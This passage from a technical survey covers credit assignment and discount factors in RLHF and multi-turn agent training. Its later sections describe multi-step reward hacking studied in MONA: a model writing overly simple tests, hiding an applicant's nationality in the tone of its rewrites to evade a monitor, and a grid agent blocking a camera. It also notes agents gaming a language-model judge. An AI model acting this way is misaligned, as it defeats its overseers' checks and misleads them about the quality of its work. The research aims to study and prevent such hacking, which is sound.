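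RED is potential-based shaping with the partial response's score as Φ. Its rewards add up to the final score minus the reward model's score for the prompt alone. That prompt score is the same for every response to the prompt, so RED preserves the original objective at γ = 1.

Li and colleagues tested it on question answering and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

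| Task | Base model | PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | LLaMA 7B | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Questions | LLaMA 3 8B | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA 7B | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA 3 8B | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 7B | +31.0 | +44.0 |

RED greatly improved results in three of the six cases and made little difference in the others. The paper calls the gains consistent, which fits the reward model's scores better than GPT-4's judgements. The published percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 prompts per test, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

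The gains probably don't come from finding exactly the right tokens. In another test, the researchers added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the total noise at the end. Even when the noise varied as much as the rewards, RED still beat ordinary PPO. This is consistent with the theory, because noise that cancels by the end is another potential.

In an experiment with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, adding RED to RLOO raised average helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27 and average harm from 0.85 to 2.05. This is unexpected because RLOO adds up all of a response's rewards and compares responses to the same prompt, so RED's constant shift should cancel. The implementation presumably kept the rewards separate for each token. In any case, two methods with the same best policy can produce very different models after limited training.

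RED also risks the length collapse that ByteDance traced to a critic copied from a reward model, because RED gives the critic a similar starting point. RED worked on short answers, but a developer who used it on long reasoning with λ below 1 might see the same collapse. Li and colleagues expect it to help little with mathematics and code without specialized data.

### Attention shares and Shapley values

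*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan et al., 2024) instead uses the reward model's attention weights to divide the final reward among the tokens. These weights determine how strongly the model draws on each token when it computes the score. Under this method, called attention-based credit, a token with 3% of the attention gets 3% of the final reward.

The shares add up to the final reward, so complete responses keep their ranking. But PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, which assumes that a token can't affect earlier rewards. Here it can, because the earlier tokens' shares depend on a score that later tokens help determine.

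Suppose the last choice in a response is between two words. The first leads to a final score of 1 and receives 20% of the attention, while the second leads to a score of 0.6 and receives 50%. The first word therefore gets a credit of 0.2 and the second gets 0.3, so training favours the lower-scoring response. The rest of each score goes to earlier tokens, and PPO doesn't count that credit towards this choice. RED avoids the problem because each of its rewards depends only on the text so far.

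In Li and colleagues' experiments, attention-based credit did worse than plain PPO on questions. With LLaMA 3, it won 28.0% of comparisons against the model from before reinforcement learning and lost 52.5%, while plain PPO won 38.0% and lost 25.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that attention weights don't capture what the score depends on.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, measure that dependence more directly. A part's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it to the response, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. If an empty response scores 0, and two phrases score 0.2 each on their own and 1 together, each phrase has a Shapley value of 0.5. RED, which uses only the order in which the phrases were written, would give 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to the second.

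Computing exact Shapley values for whole responses is impractical, since 500 tokens have about 10¹⁵⁰ subsets. *SCAR* (Cao et al., 2025) applies Shapley values to RLHF. In timings by Chen and colleagues, a PPO step took 27.0 seconds with SCAR and 11.7 without it. Shapley values also add up to the final score minus the score of an empty response. But like attention shares, they depend on the finished response, so preserving the total doesn't guarantee that PPO's updates point in the right direction.

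### Token rewards from a preference-trained model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues show that the resulting model also contains a reward for every token. For a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

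where $V^*$ is the best achievable value with the penalty included. The right-hand side is the original reward plus shaping with $V^*$ as the potential and γ = 1. If DPO has found the best policy, a developer can read off a token reward by comparing two probabilities, and this reward preserves the objective.

As a check, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and inserted two errors, a salary offer of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The rewards that a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model assigned to the tokens of both errors changed clearly, while those for the other tokens barely changed. The evidence is a handful of such examples, which they call qualitative.

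*DPO Meets PPO* turns these rewards into a training method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). It first trains a DPO model, then runs PPO with this reward at each token:

$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty, and the last token can also receive a score from an ordinary reward model.

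If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ and there is no final score, the reference model cancels, leaving the reward used in on-policy distillation with the DPO model as the teacher. The DPO model is then already the best policy under this reward, so RTO can improve on it only by weighting the first term more heavily or by adding the final score.

With Llama 3 8B, RTO won 27.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, after a correction for length. PPO won 19.5% and DPO 17.4%. RTO also matched PPO with an eighth of the data. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of giving each token its own reward, because RTO learned from both the DPO model and a small reward model, while PPO had one larger reward model.

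RTO preserves the original objective only if the DPO model is perfectly trained. In practice the model has errors, so the objective changes somewhat. The paper recommends the additional final score partly because it keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short. Exact token rewards would add up to the final reward minus a constant, and would not push responses toward either extreme.

### How much faster token rewards could be

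*DPO Meets PPO* also offers a proof that token rewards make learning easier. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens and every response has $H$ of them. A learner that sees only one score per response may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best. With token rewards, the number falls to

$$A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)},$$

where ξ measures how predictable good responses are. With a vocabulary of two, 20 tokens per response and ξ = 4, this is 32 attempts instead of about a million.

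The proof assumes that an excellent model $\pi^*$ exists and that each token's reward is the logarithm of the probability $\pi^*$ gives it. It also assumes that $\pi^*$ gives at least one response a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more. By adding up the rewards, the learner can track the probability of a response so far. Once this falls below $A^{-\xi}$, no continuation can be the best response, so the learner discards them all. It needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ attempts to rule out every bad beginning.

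The result depends mostly on these assumptions. A reward that is zero until the last token is also a token reward, but it wouldn't let the learner discard anything early. The rewards in the proof help because $\pi^*$ already reflects how each beginning is likely to end. The comparison also puts learning from one score at a disadvantage, since it assumes that the learner learns nothing about similar responses from trying one.

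Even the smaller number is far too large to be practical. With 32,000 possible tokens and a best response whose probability is one in a billion, ξ is about 2 and the limit is about 3 × 10¹³ attempts. Language models learn from far fewer attempts because they generalize, which the proof doesn't account for.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

In mathematics, a reasoning step is a natural unit of credit. A process reward model takes a partial solution and scores its latest step. Its training labels come from people who mark steps as right or wrong, or from sampled continuations like those in *VinePPO*. *DeepSeekMath* tried such scores with GRPO, giving each token the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones. On two mathematics benchmarks, this worked better than giving each response a single score.

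A sum of step scores is a new objective, though, because it pays for having many good steps. Compare a correct solution of five steps, each scoring 0.9, with a wrong one that has 19 steps scoring 0.9 and a final error scoring 0.1:

| How the step scores count | Correct, 5 steps | Wrong, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, γ = 1 | 4.5 | 17.2 |
| Sum, γ = 0.9 per step | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
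| Potential, with a verifier at the end | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last row uses a potential of 0.5 for the prompt. The wrong solution scores higher under both sums, though discounting narrows the gap.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding up γ-discounted step rewards is the main reason policies exploit process reward models. Their method, PURE, instead sets the value of a partial solution to the lowest score among its remaining steps, so more good steps can't make up for a bad one.

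They trained three base models. Training collapsed almost immediately when they summed the scores, but when they used the lowest score instead, the models performed about as well as models trained with a verifier, after 30% as many training steps. Their best model, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also used a verifier for 10% of the training problems. It scored 82.5% on problems from AMC 2023, a high-school competition, and averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks.

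A more accurate step model would solve the problem only if neutral steps received zero reward, as they do when training rewards changes in the score. In the example above, the scores are all reasonable, since the good steps score high and the error scores low, but the wrong solution still has the higher total.

The reply is right that scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step also requires an accurate model. If the model wrongly flags 2% of good steps, a sound five-step solution has a 90% chance of having no steps flagged, but a sound 50-step solution has only a 36% chance. Training would then favour short solutions. A solution that makes a mistake and corrects it also keeps its low score, even though its answer is right. Adding a verifier helped PURE, which suggests that its step model could still be exploited.

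Using the sum of the step scores or the lowest step score as the reward changes the original objective, but using the step model as a potential preserves it, as long as the verifier still scores the final answer.

### Grouping tokens into larger actions

*MA-RLHF* (Chai et al., 2024) shortens the distance to the reward by treating several tokens as one macro-action. With five tokens per action, a response of 1,000 tokens has 200 steps. At γ = 0.99 per step, the first action receives 13% of the final reward, compared with 0.004% if each token were a separate action. With the default λ of 0.95, the reward reaches back about 100 tokens instead of 20.

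With γ = 1, grouping leaves the objective unchanged because the final reward stays where it was. With a smaller γ, grouping acts like a milder discount, so the objective still changes, but less.

Grouping tokens, like treating the whole response as one action, doesn't change the basic policy gradient when there is no critic and γ = 1. Any benefit must come from the critic, λ, or details of PPO such as how it limits each update. Chai and colleagues report matching the performance of standard RLHF with 1.7 to 2 times faster training. Chen and colleagues object that groups fixed in advance are coarse and may not fit the meaning of the text.

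### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen and colleagues question whether assigning credit more finely helps when the reward comes from human preferences. People judge responses by claims, tone and whether they follow instructions, and the reward model adds its own errors. Dividing one uncertain score among hundreds of tokens could magnify those errors.

The S2T-RLHF method first divides the reward among sentences. For each sentence, it deletes up to three different words, one at a time, and records how each deletion changes the reward model's score for the whole response. It uses these changes to estimate each sentence's influence, then converts the influences into shares of the reward with a bargaining formula. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

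Training uses the shares only as weights. If $A$ is the advantage of the whole response and $w_t$ is a token's share, the token's advantage is

$$A_t = A\left[(1-m) + m\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right],$$

where $\bar w$ is the average share, $m$ sets how much the shares matter, and the clip keeps extreme values within bounds. The shares are never negative, so all tokens in a response are pushed in the same direction as $A$. A sound sentence in a bad response gets a smaller or larger penalty, but never a reward.

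The method preserves the size of the total reward, but not necessarily the objective. If the weights depended only on the text before each token, they would change how fast the model learns at each position, much as dropping the $\gamma^t$ factor does. But they also depend on the chosen token and the text after it, so the best policy may change.

The evidence for stability is mixed. These averages over three training runs cover the first 1,000 steps and steps 5,000 to 6,000:

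| Method | Change in PPO's objective between checkpoints, early | The same, late | Distance from reference model (KL), late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Sentence shares only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Token shares only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| Both (S2T-RLHF) | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

S2T-RLHF had the smoothest objective, but it moved further from the reference model than standard RLHF did. The reported spreads for the objective are also larger than its averages. At a higher learning rate, the training rewards of attention-based credit and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while those of S2T-RLHF did not. That comparison comes from an illustrative run, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

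A separate reward model judged the trained models on five datasets. S2T-RLHF beat standard RLHF on all five, SCAR on four and attention-based credit on three. Many of the margins were small. For instance, on the dataset used for training, S2T-RLHF won 45.8% of comparisons with SCAR and lost 44.1%.

Identifying the important sentences seems to explain little of this. When Chen and colleagues gave every sentence an equal share, the model won 51.4% of comparisons with standard RLHF and lost 38.8%. With the bargaining formula, it won 53.3% and lost 38.3%. The full method made each training step 82% slower, mostly because of the word deletions, so the equal split seems the better trade-off, although its objective was less smooth.

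In their theory, Chen and colleagues also make the doubtful claim that with γ near 1, a final reward makes the advantages of early tokens much noisier than those of late ones. Their formula multiplies the reward's variance by $\gamma^{2(T-t)}$, which is the same for every token at γ = 1 and smaller for early tokens when γ is below 1. An accurate critic could create the pattern they describe, because it predicts the reward better towards the end of the response, but their argument assumes a critic that explains little of the reward.

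### Predicted credit and measured credit

Zhang argues that most of these scores are predictions, and people shouldn't read them as measurements of what a token caused. The survey defines a token's causal contribution by an experiment in which the model starts from the exact state before the token and continues once with the original token and once with an alternative. The contribution is the difference in reward, averaged over many repetitions. This difference depends on which alternative the researcher picks and which policy writes the rest of the response.

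Critics, process reward models and learned judges produce scores without this experiment. According to Zhang, those scores remain proxies until someone checks them against real continuations or interventions. The same applies to RED, which rewards each token by how much it changes a reward model's prediction on the unfinished text.

Shapley values and word deletion look more like experiments because they remove a word, leave the rest of the response in place and score it again with the reward model. This measures how much the score depends on the word being in the text, but training requires an estimate of how choosing that word affected the outcome. Suppose a solution begins with the decision to use algebra. Deleting the word "algebra" may hardly change the score, because all the algebra is still there. But if the model had chosen geometry, it would have written a different solution, perhaps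 a wrong one.

Records of past responses can't always show which actions deserve credit either. In an example adapted from the survey, an agent presses one of two buttons, always the one that matches a hidden coin toss, and always earns a reward of 1. The first button might work every time and the second only when it matches the coin, or the reverse. The records would be identical in both cases, so they can't show which button is better. This is mainly a problem for agents that can't fully see the world they act on. When a model writes a response without tools, the text so far is nearly the whole state, and developers can sample continuations from it.

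*VinePPO* runs nine continuations per step, which comes close to the experiment Zhang describes, but the compute required grows quickly with response length. Running continuations for only a small sample of tokens would take less compute, and the results could be used to check whether a critic, a process reward model or RED ranks those tokens correctly. An inaccurate score does limited harm when used as a potential, because the final reward corrects it. If training maximizes the score itself, as with summed step rewards, the model can learn to exploit the score's errors.

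## Discounting across turns in conversations and agent tasks

In a conversation or an agent task, the model writes a message or a command, a user or a program replies, and the model writes again. (An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser.) The reward may come only after the last turn, for example when a program checks whether the agent bought the right product. Zhang describes two nested credit problems, which are finding the turn that mattered and then finding the tokens that mattered within it.

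The replies also make the next state less predictable, because it depends on a user or a website as well as on the model's own text, and the model's input may not include everything relevant about them.

### Tokens or turns as the unit

Suppose a task takes 20 turns of 500 tokens each, with a reward of 1 at the end. A developer can apply γ once per token or once per turn. The first token of each turn then has this return:

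| Turn | γ = 0.99 per token | γ = 0.99 per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (last) | 0.007 | 1 |
| 19 | 0.00004 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.83 |

For a per-token discount to be as mild as 0.99 per turn, γ would have to be $0.99^{1/500}$, or about 0.99998.

That conversion works only if all turns have the same length. At 0.99 per turn, a 20-token clarifying question and a 5,000-token stretch of reasoning each reduce the value of the final reward by 1%. At 0.99998 per token, the question lowers it by 0.04% and the reasoning by about 10%. A per-turn discount therefore encourages the model to pack several questions or commands into one message, while a per-token discount encourages shorter reasoning.

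A per-token discount also requires deciding whether to count tokens that the model only reads. If those tokens count, opening a 10,000-token file reduces the final reward by 18% at the same γ.

A strong per-turn discount can discourage a model from asking questions. Suppose an assistant has an 80% chance of satisfying a user immediately, and a question would delay its answer by one turn. At γ = 0.99, the question is worth asking if it raises the chance above 80.8%. At γ = 0.95, the chance has to rise above 84.2%, and at γ = 0.8 or below, no improvement is enough.

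### A critic that works in turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic on whole messages. The critic's target for a message is the immediate reward plus γ times its own estimate for the situation after the reply. A policy gradient then applies the critic's advantage for the whole message to every token in it. The discount therefore applies once per turn, not once per token. An optional baseline for partly written messages uses a discount of 1.

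Zhou and colleagues chose a different discount for each kind of task:

| Task | Maximum turns | γ per turn | Effective horizon (turns) | Weight of a last-turn reward at the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective text game | 60 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.30 |
| Twenty Questions | 20 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.38 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.39 |

In each case the effective horizon is close to the length of the longest possible episode, so at the first turn, a reward at the end of that episode counts for about a third of its full value.

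In Twenty Questions, the model receives −1 for every question until it guesses the hidden word. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise its average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discounting per turn instead of per token. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to ArCHer's reuse of old conversations, which PPO discards. Their PPO baseline also treats tokens as actions and sets both γ and λ to 0.95. If both apply per token, a reward that comes 40 tokens later, after five questions of eight tokens each, has a direct weight of less than 2%.

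The paper's theory compares a turn-level critic that uses γ with a token-level critic that uses $\gamma^{1/L}$, where $L$ is the length of a message in tokens. Both value a delayed reward equally, so the comparison isolates the effect of working in turns or tokens. In the worst case, the error bound for the token-level critic is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, which is 7.6 for γ = 0.95 and 64 tokens. The token-level critic learns from its own predictions at every token, so errors can build up over more steps. The turn-level critic's advantage should disappear if both critics learn directly from the final reward, as they do at λ = 1.

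### Separate discounts between and within turns

*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that act on images, using one discount between turns and another within them. Its method, bi-level GAE, first applies GAE to whole turns, so a prediction error $k$ turns ahead has weight $(\gamma_{\text{turn}}\lambda_{\text{turn}})^k$ in a turn's advantage. It assigns that advantage to the turn's last token, then runs GAE backwards through the other tokens with $\gamma_{\text{token}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{token}}$. The paper's ordinary token-by-token version of GAE skips the tokens that the agent only observes.

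In the 20-turn example, the two-level scheme with $\gamma_{\text{turn}} = 0.99$ and $\lambda_{\text{turn}} = 0.95$ would give the final reward a direct weight of 31% at the end of the first turn. Ordinary GAE with λ = 0.95 per token would give it almost no weight. But within a turn, if $\lambda_{\text{token}} = 0.95$, the advantage estimates for tokens more than about 100 steps before the end would still depend almost entirely on the critic.

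A model with 3 billion parameters improved its average test score from 0.76 to 0.82 on five tasks, including puzzles, navigation and control of a robot arm. However, the improved version also received an extra reward at each turn from a language model that judged how well the agent described the scene and predicted what would happen next. Only one task in this comparison, writing code to reproduce a drawing, used bi-level GAE without the extra reward, and the score on that task rose from 0.78 to 0.79.

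Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on other tasks with bi-level GAE alone. They report that it gave "significant but inconsistent gains" and could make training unstable where intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. Rewards are sparsest in a task with only a final reward, so the method may help least in such tasks, where credit is hardest to assign.

In the experiments, a PPO baseline that gave every token in a turn the same advantage averaged 0.55, compared with 0.76 for token-by-token GAE. Most of the gap came from the robot arm, where the baseline scored 0.25 and token-by-token GAE scored 0.91. The baseline was slightly ahead on navigation. ArCHer also gives every token in a message the same advantage, but its messages are often a single short question, where individual tokens matter less.

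### Comparing actions from the same situation

Agent training without a critic usually doesn't discount across turns. According to *TAPO* (2026), recent methods tend to treat each step as a separate training sample and give it the advantage of the whole trajectory (all the steps in one attempt). Every turn then gets the same credit, as it would with γ = 1.

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, add a comparison between individual actions. Their method, GiGPO, runs eight attempts at the same task and looks for situations that occur more than once, such as the same page of search results. It then compares the discounted returns of the actions that the agent took there. The advantage of an action is

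$$A = A^{E} + \omega A^{S},$$

where $A^E$ compares whole attempts, $A^S$ compares actions from the same situation, and ω is 1 in the experiments.

Suppose one attempt clicks on the wrong product, goes back, clicks on the right one and buys it. Another attempt moves to the next page and never finds the product. The actions on the results page have these returns and step-level advantages, before any division by the standard deviation:

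| Action | Return, γ = 1 | $A^S$, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.95 | $A^S$, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right product | 1 | +0.33 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Wrong product | 1 | +0.33 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.60 |

With γ = 1, the wrong click scores the same as the right one because both belong to a successful attempt. With γ = 0.95, the right click scores higher because it led to the reward sooner. The wrong click still gets a positive advantage. The discount affects only $A^S$, since $A^E$ uses the undiscounted reward.

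With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.1% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. The extra calculations added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. Removing either $A^E$ or $A^S$ made the results clearly worse, but this test didn't vary γ, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the discount.

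GiGPO is still in use, and *State2State* (2026) includes it as one of its training algorithms. But GiGPO depends on repeated situations. In ALFWorld, over 65% of situations occurred more than once. Users in open conversation rarely give exactly the same reply, and when no situation repeats, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

### Rewarding a draft for later drafts

A much lower discount factor can work when every turn has its own score. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, receives the test results and the kernel's running time, and tries again. Each kernel scores 0 if it is wrong, or 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard PyTorch implementation if it is correct.

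They considered several ways of turning these scores into a reward for each turn. Suppose the model's first kernel is wrong, its second is correct at half the standard speed, and its third is correct at 1.5 times that speed. The scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8, and the rewards would be:

| Rule | Kernel 1 | Kernel 2 | Kernel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Best score, given to every turn | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
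| Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 1.80 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.8 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.44 | 1.80 |

Baronio and colleagues found that rewarding each kernel only for its own score did not encourage poor early drafts that led to fast later ones. Giving every turn the best score ignored each turn's contribution. Among the four discounted versions, the sum with γ = 0.4 scaled best over eight turns, but it did worse on the first turn. The maximum with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns.

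The table suggests one reason the sum works better with a lower γ. At γ = 0.8, the slow second kernel gets a higher reward than the fast third one because more turns follow it. The training method compares rewards across all turns of a task, so last-turn kernels tend to look worse than they are. This error cancels on average, since it doesn't depend on what the model writes in that turn, but it adds noise. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but subtracting a separate average for each turn would.

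The final run used the sum with γ = 0.4 and four turns per attempt. On 100 new tasks, with 16 attempts of eight turns each, the results were:

| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Average speed of the best kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56% | 0.53× |
| Trained on single turns | 82% | 0.85× |
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10× |

Training across turns made the kernels faster but didn't solve more tasks. With only one turn allowed, the single-turn model was slightly better.

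γ = 0.4 would be a poor choice for a final reward. The first of four turns would get 6% of it, and the first of 20 turns would get about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Kevin can use it because a correct kernel earns something immediately and later drafts usually build on the latest one.

### When a long horizon rewards a set-up

With γ = 1 across turns, training reinforces an early action for any later reward it helps earn. An agent can learn to read the right file before editing it, but it can also learn to set up an exploit of the reward. For example, an assistant that users rate at the end of a conversation might learn to lower their expectations in its first message.

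In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) study multi-step reward hacking and a possible remedy. They define this kind of hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Such strategies can be harder to detect than a single bad action, because each step may look harmless and an early step can weaken the checks on later ones.

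MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training optimizes each step only for

$$r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t ,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the step's own reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what it actually leads to. A step is everything the model writes before the next reward or reply, so MONA uses γ = 0 between turns and not between tokens.

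### The three tests

In the test-driven development task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A language model scored the test cases for correctness but not thoroughness. The code's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but overly simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

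In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationality labels. The MONA model was unaffected by the swap and reached roughly the best score possible without nationality.

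In both tasks, the two methods received the same rewards, so the difference came from the horizon. The test-quality score and the monitor's penalty served as the approval. In the loan task, the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, and the ordinary model still hid the nationality. The monitor apparently had little influence on either result.

The third task was a small simulated grid where an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The fully myopic agent did not learn to do this, as long as the approval was accurate.

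### What MONA costs

MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it cannot learn strategies whose value the overseer does not foresee. The researchers give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. An overseer would not have approved the move, which experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant.

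The experiments measure only part of this loss. In the programming and loan tasks, most of the reward lost under MONA came from exploits, so the loss was desirable. The grid task shows a more general loss. As the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, an intermediate horizon produced good performance without the exploit. These results don't show how much useful ability a language model would lose on a long software project, where some good plans might surprise its overseer.

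Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose strategies people may not understand. They don't recommend it for current systems because they think it is probably unnecessary while developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### Why lowering γ is different

Take the programming task with invented numbers. Simple and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the model's code then passes all of the simple tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. The returns for writing the tests are:

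$$\text{simple: } 0.9 + \gamma, \qquad \text{thorough: } 0.9 + 0.6\gamma .$$

Simple tests earn $0.4\gamma$ more than thorough ones, so a lower discount factor weakens the incentive to favour them, but only γ = 0 removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO could restore the incentive's strength. If the scorer gave thorough tests an extra 0.05, training would favour them only for γ below 0.125.

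Setting γ to 0 without adding a reward for the overseer's approval would stop training from reinforcing useful preparation as well as steps that set up later exploits. MONA therefore uses the overseer's judgement in place of the later rewards. Lowering λ alone would not stop training from reinforcing the setup steps, since the critic's predictions would still carry the value of later exploits back to them.

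MONA's approval resembles the token rewards from shaping, but it has the opposite purpose. If the approval equalled the true change in expected later reward, training with γ = 0 would favour the same actions as ordinary training, including exploits. MONA is safer only where the overseer's judgement differs from what would earn reward.

The researchers showed this in the loan task. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used its decision as the approval, instead of asking for a judgement. The trained model again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to that tone. Running continuations from an intermediate step measures credit well, but here it brought the exploit back.

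A developer could also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts rewards for a fixed number of further steps and ignores everything after that, whereas a discount factor between zero and one shrinks later rewards without removing them entirely. Even with the cut-off, later rewards can still influence a step indirectly if that step counts the next step's reward and the next step's action depends on the reward after that.

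### Does a short training horizon make a deployed model short-sighted?

MONA can't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Similarly, the VAGEN agents learned generic descriptions that the language-model judge rewarded regardless of the scene. This was most evident with bi-level GAE, which delivers the judge's reward to each turn more directly. The accuracy of each step's score matters more when the horizon is short.

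MONA also removes only one reason for a model to plan an exploit, and the model could still plan one because of what it learned elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), which questions the value of myopic training because a model might learn on its own to optimize for a goal while it runs. They also note that models trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs, so a myopic training method doesn't necessarily produce a myopic model.

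After training, the model keeps the habits that rewards reinforced and whatever ability to plan it had before, but not γ itself. Its pretraining data included many plans written by people, and later training with a low γ may not weaken what it learned from them. But training with γ = 1 over hundreds of turns could strengthen a general tendency to give up something now for a later reward.

These experiments don't settle the question. MONA's language-model tasks had only two steps, and the tests measured whether the model exploited those same kinds of task. Kevin kept improving its kernels over eight turns after training on four with γ = 0.4, which shows that a short horizon needn't prevent useful work over a longer one, though repeated improvement with feedback is different from planning ahead. Yeo and colleagues observed what they considered short-term thinking after discounting the correctness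 reward, but they applied the discount per token within one response.

A more direct test would train copies of one model on the same multi-turn tasks, each with a different per-turn discount, such as 0, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Researchers would then test the copies, without further training, on new tasks where giving up some reward early leads to more reward many turns later. Some tasks should reward honest preparation and others should reward an exploit. A safety argument for short horizons would be strongest if the copies trained with a lower γ used fewer exploits on the new tasks but still did most of the honest preparation.
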